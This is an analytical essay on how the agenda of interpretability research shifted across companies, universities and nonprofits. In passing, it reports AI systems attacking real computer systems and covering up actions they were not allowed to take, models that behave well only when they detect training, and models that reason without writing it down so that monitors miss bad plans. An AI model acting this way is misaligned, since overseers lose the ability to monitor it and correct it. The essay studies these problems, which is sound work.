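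Researchers moved away from autoencoders more suddenly than they might have on the evidence alone. Lee Sharkey's group had already turned to breaking down a model's weights because they doubted the theory of features behind autoencoders, and outside tests early in 2025 had gone badly. Yet agarriga places the turning point at Google DeepMind's announcement that it was giving the method lower priority. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still introduced them as promising that same month. After the announcement, people told agarriga that autoencoders don't work and hinted that it was time to find another subject. Although autoencoders had not helped in agarriga's own research on small networks, agarriga considered this an overcorrection.

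It is reasonable to give the announcement extra weight, because a team that has spent more than a year building a tool has a strong incentive to defend it. The team's decision to give up on the tool is therefore stronger evidence against it than a rival's criticism. I suspect prestige explains some of the speed, but agarriga's account rests on conversations, and nobody surveyed researchers before and after the announcement.

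The single neuron is the best candidate for a useful topic that the field neglected. University researchers had studied individual neurons in language models for years, but the field turned to autoencoders after Anthropic and OpenAI published discouraging reports in 2023. If Cammarata's estimate is right and most neurons have one main function, the field spent around three years and a great deal of computing power working around a much smaller problem than it had feared. Any group with an open model and a few GPUs could have checked this sooner.

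The companies are only partly to blame for that. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite academic critics, including Belinkov, who had questioned studying neurons one by one before either company's paper appeared. The estimate is also still preliminary. But a doctoral student needs unusual confidence to spend a year on something that two of the best-equipped teams in the field have reported is hopeless.

### Google DeepMind's new questions

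In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had changed its whole approach, not just given up one tool. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should work directly on problems that matter for safety instead of treating the complete reverse-engineering of networks as the main goal.

The team starts from the goal of making sure that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, goes well. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that will be useful sooner, because it thinks AGI might be only two to five years away. The team has also found that researchers easily fool themselves about whether they are making progress. It therefore recommends that each project have a "North Star", an intermediate goal that clearly matters for safety, and a "proxy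 task", which researchers can use to measure progress toward that goal on today's models.

One project on the MATS training programme shows how this works. The North Star was to control what a model learns when every example in its training data contains the same misleading cue and nobody can remove it. For instance, a capable model might detect hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when they are present. For the proxy task, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang trained a model on such data and tried to stop it from learning the cue without changing the data. Several ideas failed before they succeeded by removing the directions for the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

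The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning. They can still follow their curiosity for a limited period. The team itself aims for two weeks, then looks for an objective test of what it has found. It says researchers who can't find a test should usually move on.

The team's work on sparse autoencoders is the main cautionary example. For months the team tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. It could measure this precisely, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful. Nanda said in a talk that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. The team learned faster once it asked what autoencoders could do. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that activate when a model recognises a person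 or thing it knows facts about. Steering with those features could make a model invent an answer or claim not to know one. But when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, simpler methods usually worked better. The team concluded that autoencoders were not useful enough to justify "the field's levels of investment".

That is a judgement about other people's time as well as the team's own, and the team asked researchers in industry and academia to join it. It did not ask everyone to follow. It described ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, wanted part of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven research, and told readers that they could judge better than Google DeepMind what they personally could contribute.

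Google DeepMind's agenda also came partly from its academic critics. Its team thanks several outsiders, including Casper and Potts, for making the same points earlier. Casper had written, in reply to a comment on the 2023 series, that toy problems should at some point lead to competitive engineering, and that six years of work on circuits had shown no clear trend in that direction. The critics' arguments seem to have reached many more people once a company team repeated them.

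Dan Hendrycks, one of the longest-standing sceptics, was less gracious in the comments under the post. He had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved problems in AI safety in 2021, and thought the outcome was foreseeable. He blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah for the years when one approach dominated. Olah led this work at OpenAI before he helped start Anthropic, so if Hendrycks is right, the field was following him at least as much as a company.

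### The replies

Google DeepMind's critics disagreed with different parts of the argument. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to asking in advance how a project will make a difference. He thought that question was nearly impossible to answer for the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had worked out the theory. On this view, requiring work to make a difference within ten years would exclude some of the best science.

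Rohin Shah, who also works at Google DeepMind, answered that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people sincerely believe such improvements can reduce the risk from AI by a lot. Ngo accepted parts of this and clarified his fear that work meant to make models safer would drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Another reader pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that safety researchers now worry about.

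The Google DeepMind team agreed that undirected research might produce the biggest discoveries, and reported that its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But it argued that researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it. The team also admitted that it found it hard to tell whether too many people were working on ambitious reverse-engineering. This considerably weakens its advice to outsiders, because whether one more person should change direction depends on how many people already work on each approach, and nobody had counted.

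In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI, giving a personal opinion, disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Gao proposes measuring how well researchers understand a model by replacing parts of it with their explanations. If the explanation of a feature is right, researchers should be able to use it to predict when the feature is active, and the model should work as well as before when those predictions replace the real activations. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of this kind, so researchers have to start with less strict ones.

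Gao compares two circuits to show progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and they didn't try to explain the blocks of neurons. OpenAI's newer work explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

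The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, as Gao partly concedes, because OpenAI trained new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 group explained a model that already existed. The technique can't scale to frontier models. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small model from 2018, from which researchers might then learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. A commenter doubted that full understanding was possible, since a person can't keep all the detail of a large model in mind.

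Gao also argues for deeper understanding even if it takes longer. AGI may look very different from current models, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. On this argument, Google DeepMind's concern with the future is a reason to doubt its preference for quick tests, because a method that researchers tuned on a proxy task in 2025 might fail without warning if the models of 2030 work differently.

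The team was aware of that danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes openly about its plan to lie. Such a detector would do very well on a badly chosen test but miss real deception. The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, sees a deeper conflict and argues that researchers must commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. That choice seems too stark, because the accuracy of predictions about a model's behavior is also a metric, and researchers usually need some understanding of the model to predict its behavior correctly.

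At a NeurIPS workshop that month, David Bau questioned the purpose itself. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compared the field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen had learned to turn fine glass into spectacles. In 1609 Galileo ground his own lenses, built a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. The senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives people a similar chance to ask what thinking is, because researchers can take apart a second example of it.

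A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great questions of his time and expected the telescope to help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the piece. The revision brings Bau's view closer to that of Google DeepMind, which also wants exploration to start somewhere promising. But Galileo could make his own telescope within days of hearing about the invention, while an academic curious about Claude can't make another Claude.

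Bau sorts interpretability research into three kinds: catching AI systems that deceive us, helping people learn from AI, and basic science. Bau considers the second the most important and thinks researchers do too little of it, but it hardly comes up in the rest of the argument. As an example, Bau recommends Lisa Schut's work on teaching people things that only an AI had known. A company with a safety team has an obvious reason to work on deception, so helping people learn from AI can remain its lowest priority even if nobody there opposes it.

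### Who can afford to be curious

The pragmatic agenda also favours questions that companies are best placed to answer. Google DeepMind recommends studying real examples of worrying behaviour in current models, and new behaviours that few people have examined. Outsiders can do some of this with open models, and simple methods need less computing power, as the team notes. But the newest behaviours usually appear first in models whose internals only the company can see.

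Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic shows what that advantage allows. Lindsey told the Google DeepMind team that objective tasks are useful for checking a finding at the end but not much help during the research. One of Lindsey's MATS projects began with the vague question of what the "Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, really is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the Assistant. They then turned to practical questions, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to trick.

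The Google DeepMind team thought the group's excellent judgement and early access to new models justified this freedom, and added that these conditions probably don't apply to many readers. That may be sensible advice, but it would mean company researchers can explore for months while university researchers have to justify themselves after two weeks, even though universities exist partly to give people time to explore.

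### What universities reward

Universities also narrow research. In the early comment on academic interpretability, Nanda gave publishing as one reason he found so little of it useful. Reverse-engineering a network is slow, often produces descriptions rather than scores, and doesn't fit the benchmarks that machine learning reviewers expect. He thought a good supervisor should probably discourage a doctoral student from a subject that was much harder to publish in, since supervisors are partly responsible for their students' careers.

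By 2024 academic fashion had turned in favor of mechanistic interpretability, and students wanted to work on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe researchers adopting the label for work they were already doing, because students need advisers and funders need people to fund. They note that charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had granted millions of dollars for the subject. A university group that changed its topic in those years may have been responding to the grants or to its applicants' interests, neither of which came directly from a frontier company.

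Gao describes another incentive that affects everyone who publishes. A more rigorous explanation of a circuit can take far more work than an earlier one and look no more impressive, so researchers have little reason to write it up. An employer that doesn't depend on publications could in principle fund such work, and OpenAI did fund the research on simple circuits.

The number of papers has become a problem too. The chairs of the field's workshop report in *An analysis of AI generated content* that the share of submissions from people who were first author on more than one paper rose from about 6% in 2024 to 19% in 2026. According to a comment on the report, single-author submissions to one machine learning journal had risen thirteenfold in a year, and the journal would now limit people who publish alone to two submissions a year. AI writing tools explain part of this, but people use them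 to produce extra papers only where extra papers bring a reward. Someone who needs several papers a year will choose questions that a few weeks of work can answer, whatever the companies are doing.

So fashion would still have influenced the field if every company researcher had moved to a university, and one narrow set of questions might have replaced another. The questions are more varied when researchers work for several kinds of employer that reward different things, and to some extent the field has this. Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the field's main goal within a week. The broadest statement of what the field should work on, by Sharkey and colleagues, was a joint effort, and its two corresponding authors came from Apollo Research, not from a frontier company.

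Company teams have clearly influenced which methods other people study, and as a result the field probably wasted some work on autoencoders and did too little on neurons. But much of that influence came from particular people. If Olah and his colleagues had founded an independent institute in 2021, students would have copied its methods too. The institute couldn't have released Golden Gate Claude to the public, and it would have had less reason to prioritise the behaviour of one company's newest model over questions like Bau's.

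## What happens when the company changes course

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its main aim since 2021, which was to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks. Many researchers elsewhere had taken up the team's methods. The announcement is one of the best tests so far of the sixth premise in the case for housing this research in companies, that company backing lasts.

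A company might break up a team but keep funding interpretability, or keep the team and change what it studies. A change of subject harms long projects most, and nobody expects to explain a whole frontier model in two years. To illustrate with invented risks, suppose an organisation has a one in five chance each year of dropping its current research goal. A two-year project then has a 0.8² = 64% chance of reaching its end, and a ten-year project has a 0.8¹⁰ = 11% chance. If the yearly risk is one in ten, the ten-year project's chance rises to 35%.

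### Why a team might change

Changing course can be the right decision, since researchers anywhere should stop using a method that doesn't work. A company might also change course because its models have started doing something dangerous, or because managers want the money or people for something else. Each of these causes should leave different evidence.

| Cause | Before the change | What the researchers do | What happens to the old work |
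| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A method fails | Someone publishes poor results | Most stay and try other methods | It shrinks at other organisations too |
| A new safety need | Outsiders can see an incident or a new ability | Most stay and take on new tasks | It continues with fewer people |
| Commercial or managerial pressure | Managers refuse resources, reorganise the team or quarrel with its leaders | Senior people leave, and some explain why | The people who left continue it elsewhere |

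The causes can overlap. A company that sells AI agents to millions of customers will have more incidents to investigate, so commercial success can create a real safety need. Managers can also use a method's poor results as an excuse for a cut they already wanted.

### OpenAI's teams

Chris Olah led OpenAI's first interpretability group, the Clarity team, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He left OpenAI in December 2020. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists seven former OpenAI researchers as Anthropic's founders. Olah is the only one who had led an interpretability team.

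Several of Olah's colleagues stayed at OpenAI when he left. Gabriel Goh was the first author of the study of neurons in CLIP, which came out in March 2021, after Olah had gone, and Nick Cammarata was still publishing from OpenAI in 2023. Olah kept studying circuits at Anthropic, so he evidently didn't think the work had failed. Dario Amodei later told the interviewer Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to leave and pursue your own, which sounds like a disagreement with management.

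OpenAI's next well-known interpretability result came two years later, in May 2023, when a rebuilt team that included Goh and Cammarata used GPT-4 to write and score explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In July the company announced Superalignment, a programme to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the programme 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led Superalignment. Their plan included automated searches of a model's internals for signs of trouble, and they also oversaw part of the company's interpretability work.

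The programme lasted less than a year. William Saunders, a co-author of the neuron study, left in February 2024. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and that the team had never received anything near 20%. OpenAI said it reorganised to spread safety work more widely through its research.

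Almost everything here is consistent with managerial pressure. The leaders left, one of them complained about resources, and no published result had discredited their methods. Sutskever had also voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the previous November, so the quarrel was about much more than interpretability. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise of computing power, because the promise covered four years and outsiders could not see how much the team had used. OpenAI could have said that most of the 20% was still to come.

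Yet the interpretability research continued. The paper on GPT-4's sparse autoencoders came out in June 2024, about three weeks after the resignations, and listed Sutskever and Leike among its authors. Jeffrey Wu, its last author, also left that year, but Leo Gao, Tom Dupré la Tour and Dan Mossing stayed. In 2025 Dupré la Tour and Mossing helped trace widespread misbehaviour in GPT-4o to a "misaligned persona", and Gao and Mossing worked on training small models with simple circuits. The work on small models can't help with a frontier model any time soon, so OpenAI was still funding long-term research a year and a half after it dissolved the programme.

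The premise therefore holds for OpenAI only if "backing" means paying somebody to do interpretability, because the company did not keep a team together under leaders with a plan. OpenAI did lose something through the departures. By 2026 Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who had moved to Goodfire and whom The Information describes as a former OpenAI researcher.

The field lost less than OpenAI did, because Olah and Leike both continued their work at Anthropic. Having a second company willing to hire them protected their research from upheaval at OpenAI, but their moves also put more of the field's senior people in one company.

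### Anthropic's new priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's old agenda as breaking models down into interpretable components and working out how those components interact to produce behaviour. Over the past year the team has moved towards research it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

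Lindsey's first reason is that the models have become hard to monitor. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Suppose a monitor that reads text catches 90% of the bad plans a model writes down and none of the others. It catches about 86% of all bad plans if the model writes down 95% of them, but only 45% if the model writes down half. A monitor that reads activations might catch some of the rest.

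The team has also had incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its surroundings influenced the decision, which Lindsey considers natural questions for interpretability. The team also hopes to prevent some of these problems by predicting how training will affect a model's alignment.

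Evidence from outside Anthropic confirms the need. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. There is less evidence that interpretability can meet the need. When Anthropic investigated the cybersecurity incidents, it learned more from a simple test of the model's behaviour than from its tools for reading activations.

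Disappointment with the old methods probably contributed too. Sparse autoencoders were expensive and did poorly in outside tests, so a team with a fixed number of people would have had good reason to reconsider even if Claude had behaved perfectly.

However, the prospects for the old aim may have improved just as Anthropic turned away from it. Cammarata now thinks that design faults caused much of the apparent disorder in InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers first studied circuits. Hardly any neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable, but with ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. An image network is very different from Claude, and Cammarata calls the wider theory a working hypothesis. If it holds for frontier models, though, Anthropic's team would be in an excellent position to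 pursue it because it has access to Claude, but the team has just made such work a lower priority.

By the time of the announcement, the team had been changing for a year, and so had its publications. On its team page, Anthropic describes applying its methods more and more to real models. Recent projects there include translating Claude's activations into readable text and studying how concepts of emotion affect a model. The timing also suggests a commercial explanation, since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, two weeks before the announcement, but a decision made for the stock market that month can't explain research from months earlier.

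Commercial pressure could have worked more slowly. In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027, and argued that customers avoid using AI in high-stakes finance partly because nobody can set firm limits on what it will do. A horizon of 6 to 18 months from December 2026 runs from June 2027 to June 2028, which roughly fits the chief executive's goal. Lindsey also lists "legible public communication" about the causes of misalignment among the growing needs. After an AI attacks real systems, the public needs such explanations, but so does a company that wants to keep its customers.

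A new safety need is still the best explanation, since Lindsey mentions it first and outsiders can see it too. We can't tell how much the commercial motive mattered, because it would have pushed the team in the same direction. Stronger evidence would come from a case where the two conflict, such as an investigation that the team thinks is important but that would delay a profitable release.

The team has kept some long-term work, which it describes as basic science of model cognition and generalisation (how models apply what they learn in training to new situations). It is also trying to describe models at several levels of abstraction. For example, a researcher might study the character a chatbot plays without first explaining every neuron involved. Some of this work comes from outside the old programme, since in 2023 Anthropic listed mechanistic interpretability and the study of how AI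 systems learn and generalise as separate priorities. A researcher who joined in 2022 to reverse-engineer whole networks may find little of that project in the new agenda.

Even so, Anthropic kept to its old direction for a long time. More than four years passed between the company's founding and the start of the shift, slightly longer than the term of the grant that funds Northeastern University's service for experiments on large open models. Anthropic had also warned in 2023 that interpretability was only its current direction.

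### Can outsiders check a team's independence?

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In a list of common objections, the team asked whether it was arguing for the change because it needed to prove itself useful to Google, and answered no. It said it had "a lot of autonomy" to pursue long-term impact as it thought best, and pointed out that people outside the AI companies, including Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for broadly the same approach.

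Anyone can check part of this answer. Casper's criticisms date from 2023, well before the team's change of direction. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists fourteen outputs from Google DeepMind's safety researchers, including the new agenda and the team's own negative results on sparse autoencoders. Those results came out just over eight months before the agenda.

Outside researchers can also test the technical reasons. The team found that dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, leaves an error that shows no sign of disappearing. Another difficulty is self-repair. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so a part that matters can look unimportant. Both claims concern networks in general, so a university group could test them on an open model. There is therefore good evidence that disappointing results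 caused much of the change, whether or not the team had the freedom it described.

The claim about autonomy is much harder to check. A team can choose freely and still choose what its employer wants, because the company hired people who care about problems its models have, and people with other interests may have left. Members could honestly say that they choose their own work and not notice this. Budgets, refused requests and the accounts of former members would help, but the first two are private.

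The team's next work is consistent with either explanation. In January 2026 several of its members published *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, on classifiers that need little compute and read a model's activations to detect misuse. Google has used such probes in Gemini. This work protects the public and is plainly useful to Google. But in December 2025 the company had released Gemma Scope 2, a large set of tools for outside researchers. A manager interested only in products would have had little reason to fund it, unless most of the work was already done.

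The team's name doesn't indicate what it studies. Its members used to do work that was both mechanistic (it used a model's internals) and interpretability (it aimed to understand the model). They now accept work that meets either condition. A probe that blocks misuse qualifies even if nobody learns why the model works, and so does an explanation reached by reading the model's written reasoning. They also say that they don't much care what the team is called. Google could fund a mechanistic interpretability team for twenty years, and nobody could tell from its headcount that the original research had stopped.

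### Nonprofits, startups and universities

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in California, put much of its effort into interpretability in 2022. Its researchers found the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, which Gao later used to measure the field's progress. They also developed a strict way to test such explanations, and learned that ones they had believed often left out part of what a model was doing. In 2023 Redwood moved to AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

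Redwood, a nonprofit with no products or shareholders, gave up on the subject before Anthropic changed its agenda. Its reasons seem to have been mainly scientific. Arthur Conmy, who helped find the circuit, later joined Google DeepMind and co-wrote its new agenda with seven others, so he has seen both a nonprofit and a company turn away from this kind of research.

Startups can be even less steady. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun were at Conjecture, a London startup, when they helped write the 2022 report that brought sparse autoencoders to many people's attention. Conjecture soon moved on to a different plan for building safe AI. Sharkey and Braun then worked at Apollo Research, and by 2025 both were at Goodfire. They were able to continue interpretability research at each organisation because they worked on models they could take with them, whereas Lindsey's group would lose access to Claude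 if it left Anthropic.

University projects can lose their money for reasons unrelated to research. At the end of July 2025 the US National Science Foundation suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, after the government accused the university of discrimination and antisemitism. The suspended grants included the main grant of the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, which had to look for emergency donations. A federal judge ordered the foundation to restore the grants in August, but a project with monthly salaries and computing bills can lose staff before a court rules. The institute doesn't specialise in interpretability, but the same foundation funds Northeastern's service and pays that grant in stages.

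Private donors can also fail. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the managers of its charitable fund resigned and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had led Anthropic's $580 million funding round earlier that year. Anthropic already had its money and carried on, but a small nonprofit waiting for its next payment was in a much worse position.

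When a company changes course, its researchers usually still have GPUs but may have to stop working on their subject. A tenured professor who loses a grant keeps the job and the right to choose a subject, but may no longer be able to pay for students and GPUs. The professor's position is safer for a project that needs many years and little equipment. For a project that needs a cluster, it is hard to say which risk is worse, because a professor without funding can do little of the work.

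Spreading interpretability research across several organisations helps protect it if they change course at different times. Suppose four organisations pursue the same aim, and each independently has a one in five chance of dropping it every year. After three years, the chance that all four have stopped is only about 6%. But their decisions are not independent, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved in the same direction within about a year. This shared shift does no harm if both were responding to good evidence. If they were responding to the same competitive pressures, a third frontier company would offer less protection than a university or a nonprofit. Neither company's change ended ambitious interpretability work, which continues with Gao at OpenAI and Cammarata at Goodfire.

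### Shares and resignations

Company shares affect what researchers do and what outsiders learn about it. Staff typically earn their shares over several years, so they lose money by leaving early. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the condition. Until then, people who left had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so we can infer little about why they left from the fact that many did not complain.

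Anthropic's listing creates a similar conflict for people who stay. A researcher with $5 million in shares who found a problem in Claude, and expected the news to lower the share price by 4%, would expect to lose $200,000 by publishing it. Most people in that position might still publish, but an academic studying the same model would not have to consider the share price. But being able to sell shares also makes it easier to resign, since someone who has sold a few million dollars' worth doesn't need the salary.

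In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands that substantially hurt its own interests, and considers its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Anthropic's new shareholders have not yet had to decide how much such stands are worth to them. The interpretability team's budget after a year of bad results would be a better test of that than anything that could have happened in the first two weeks of trading.

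For now, a research team's best protection may be that good researchers are hard to replace. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the most sought-after scientists has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that these scientists use their bargaining power to argue with executives. OpenAI's staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. Its president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy depends on what it sees in its own technology.

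This influence has limits, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers probably made others more careful about using it. The researchers with the most bargaining power are probably those who make models more capable, and they have no obligation to care about an interpretability team's work, although the team benefits if they do.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices. According to Curi, several colleagues still at the company endorsed the criticism. Coxon's complaint was about the danger of the whole enterprise, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic had stopped supporting interpretability. But a researcher who concludes that the company is reckless may leave however well it funds the team. An institute without frontier models would mostly avoid this risk.

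On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the general case in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Some people had already left. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding the group that became METR. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and in January 2026 launched an institute to promote independent audits of AI companies.

An interpretability researcher who followed Bengio's advice would lose more than most other safety staff, because people can write policy anywhere but need access to Claude to study its activations. The new arrangements for embedded evaluators have reduced that loss a little. A researcher who left Anthropic for METR might be able to return as an outsider and read some of the same transcripts, but Anthropic would have to agree to each extension.
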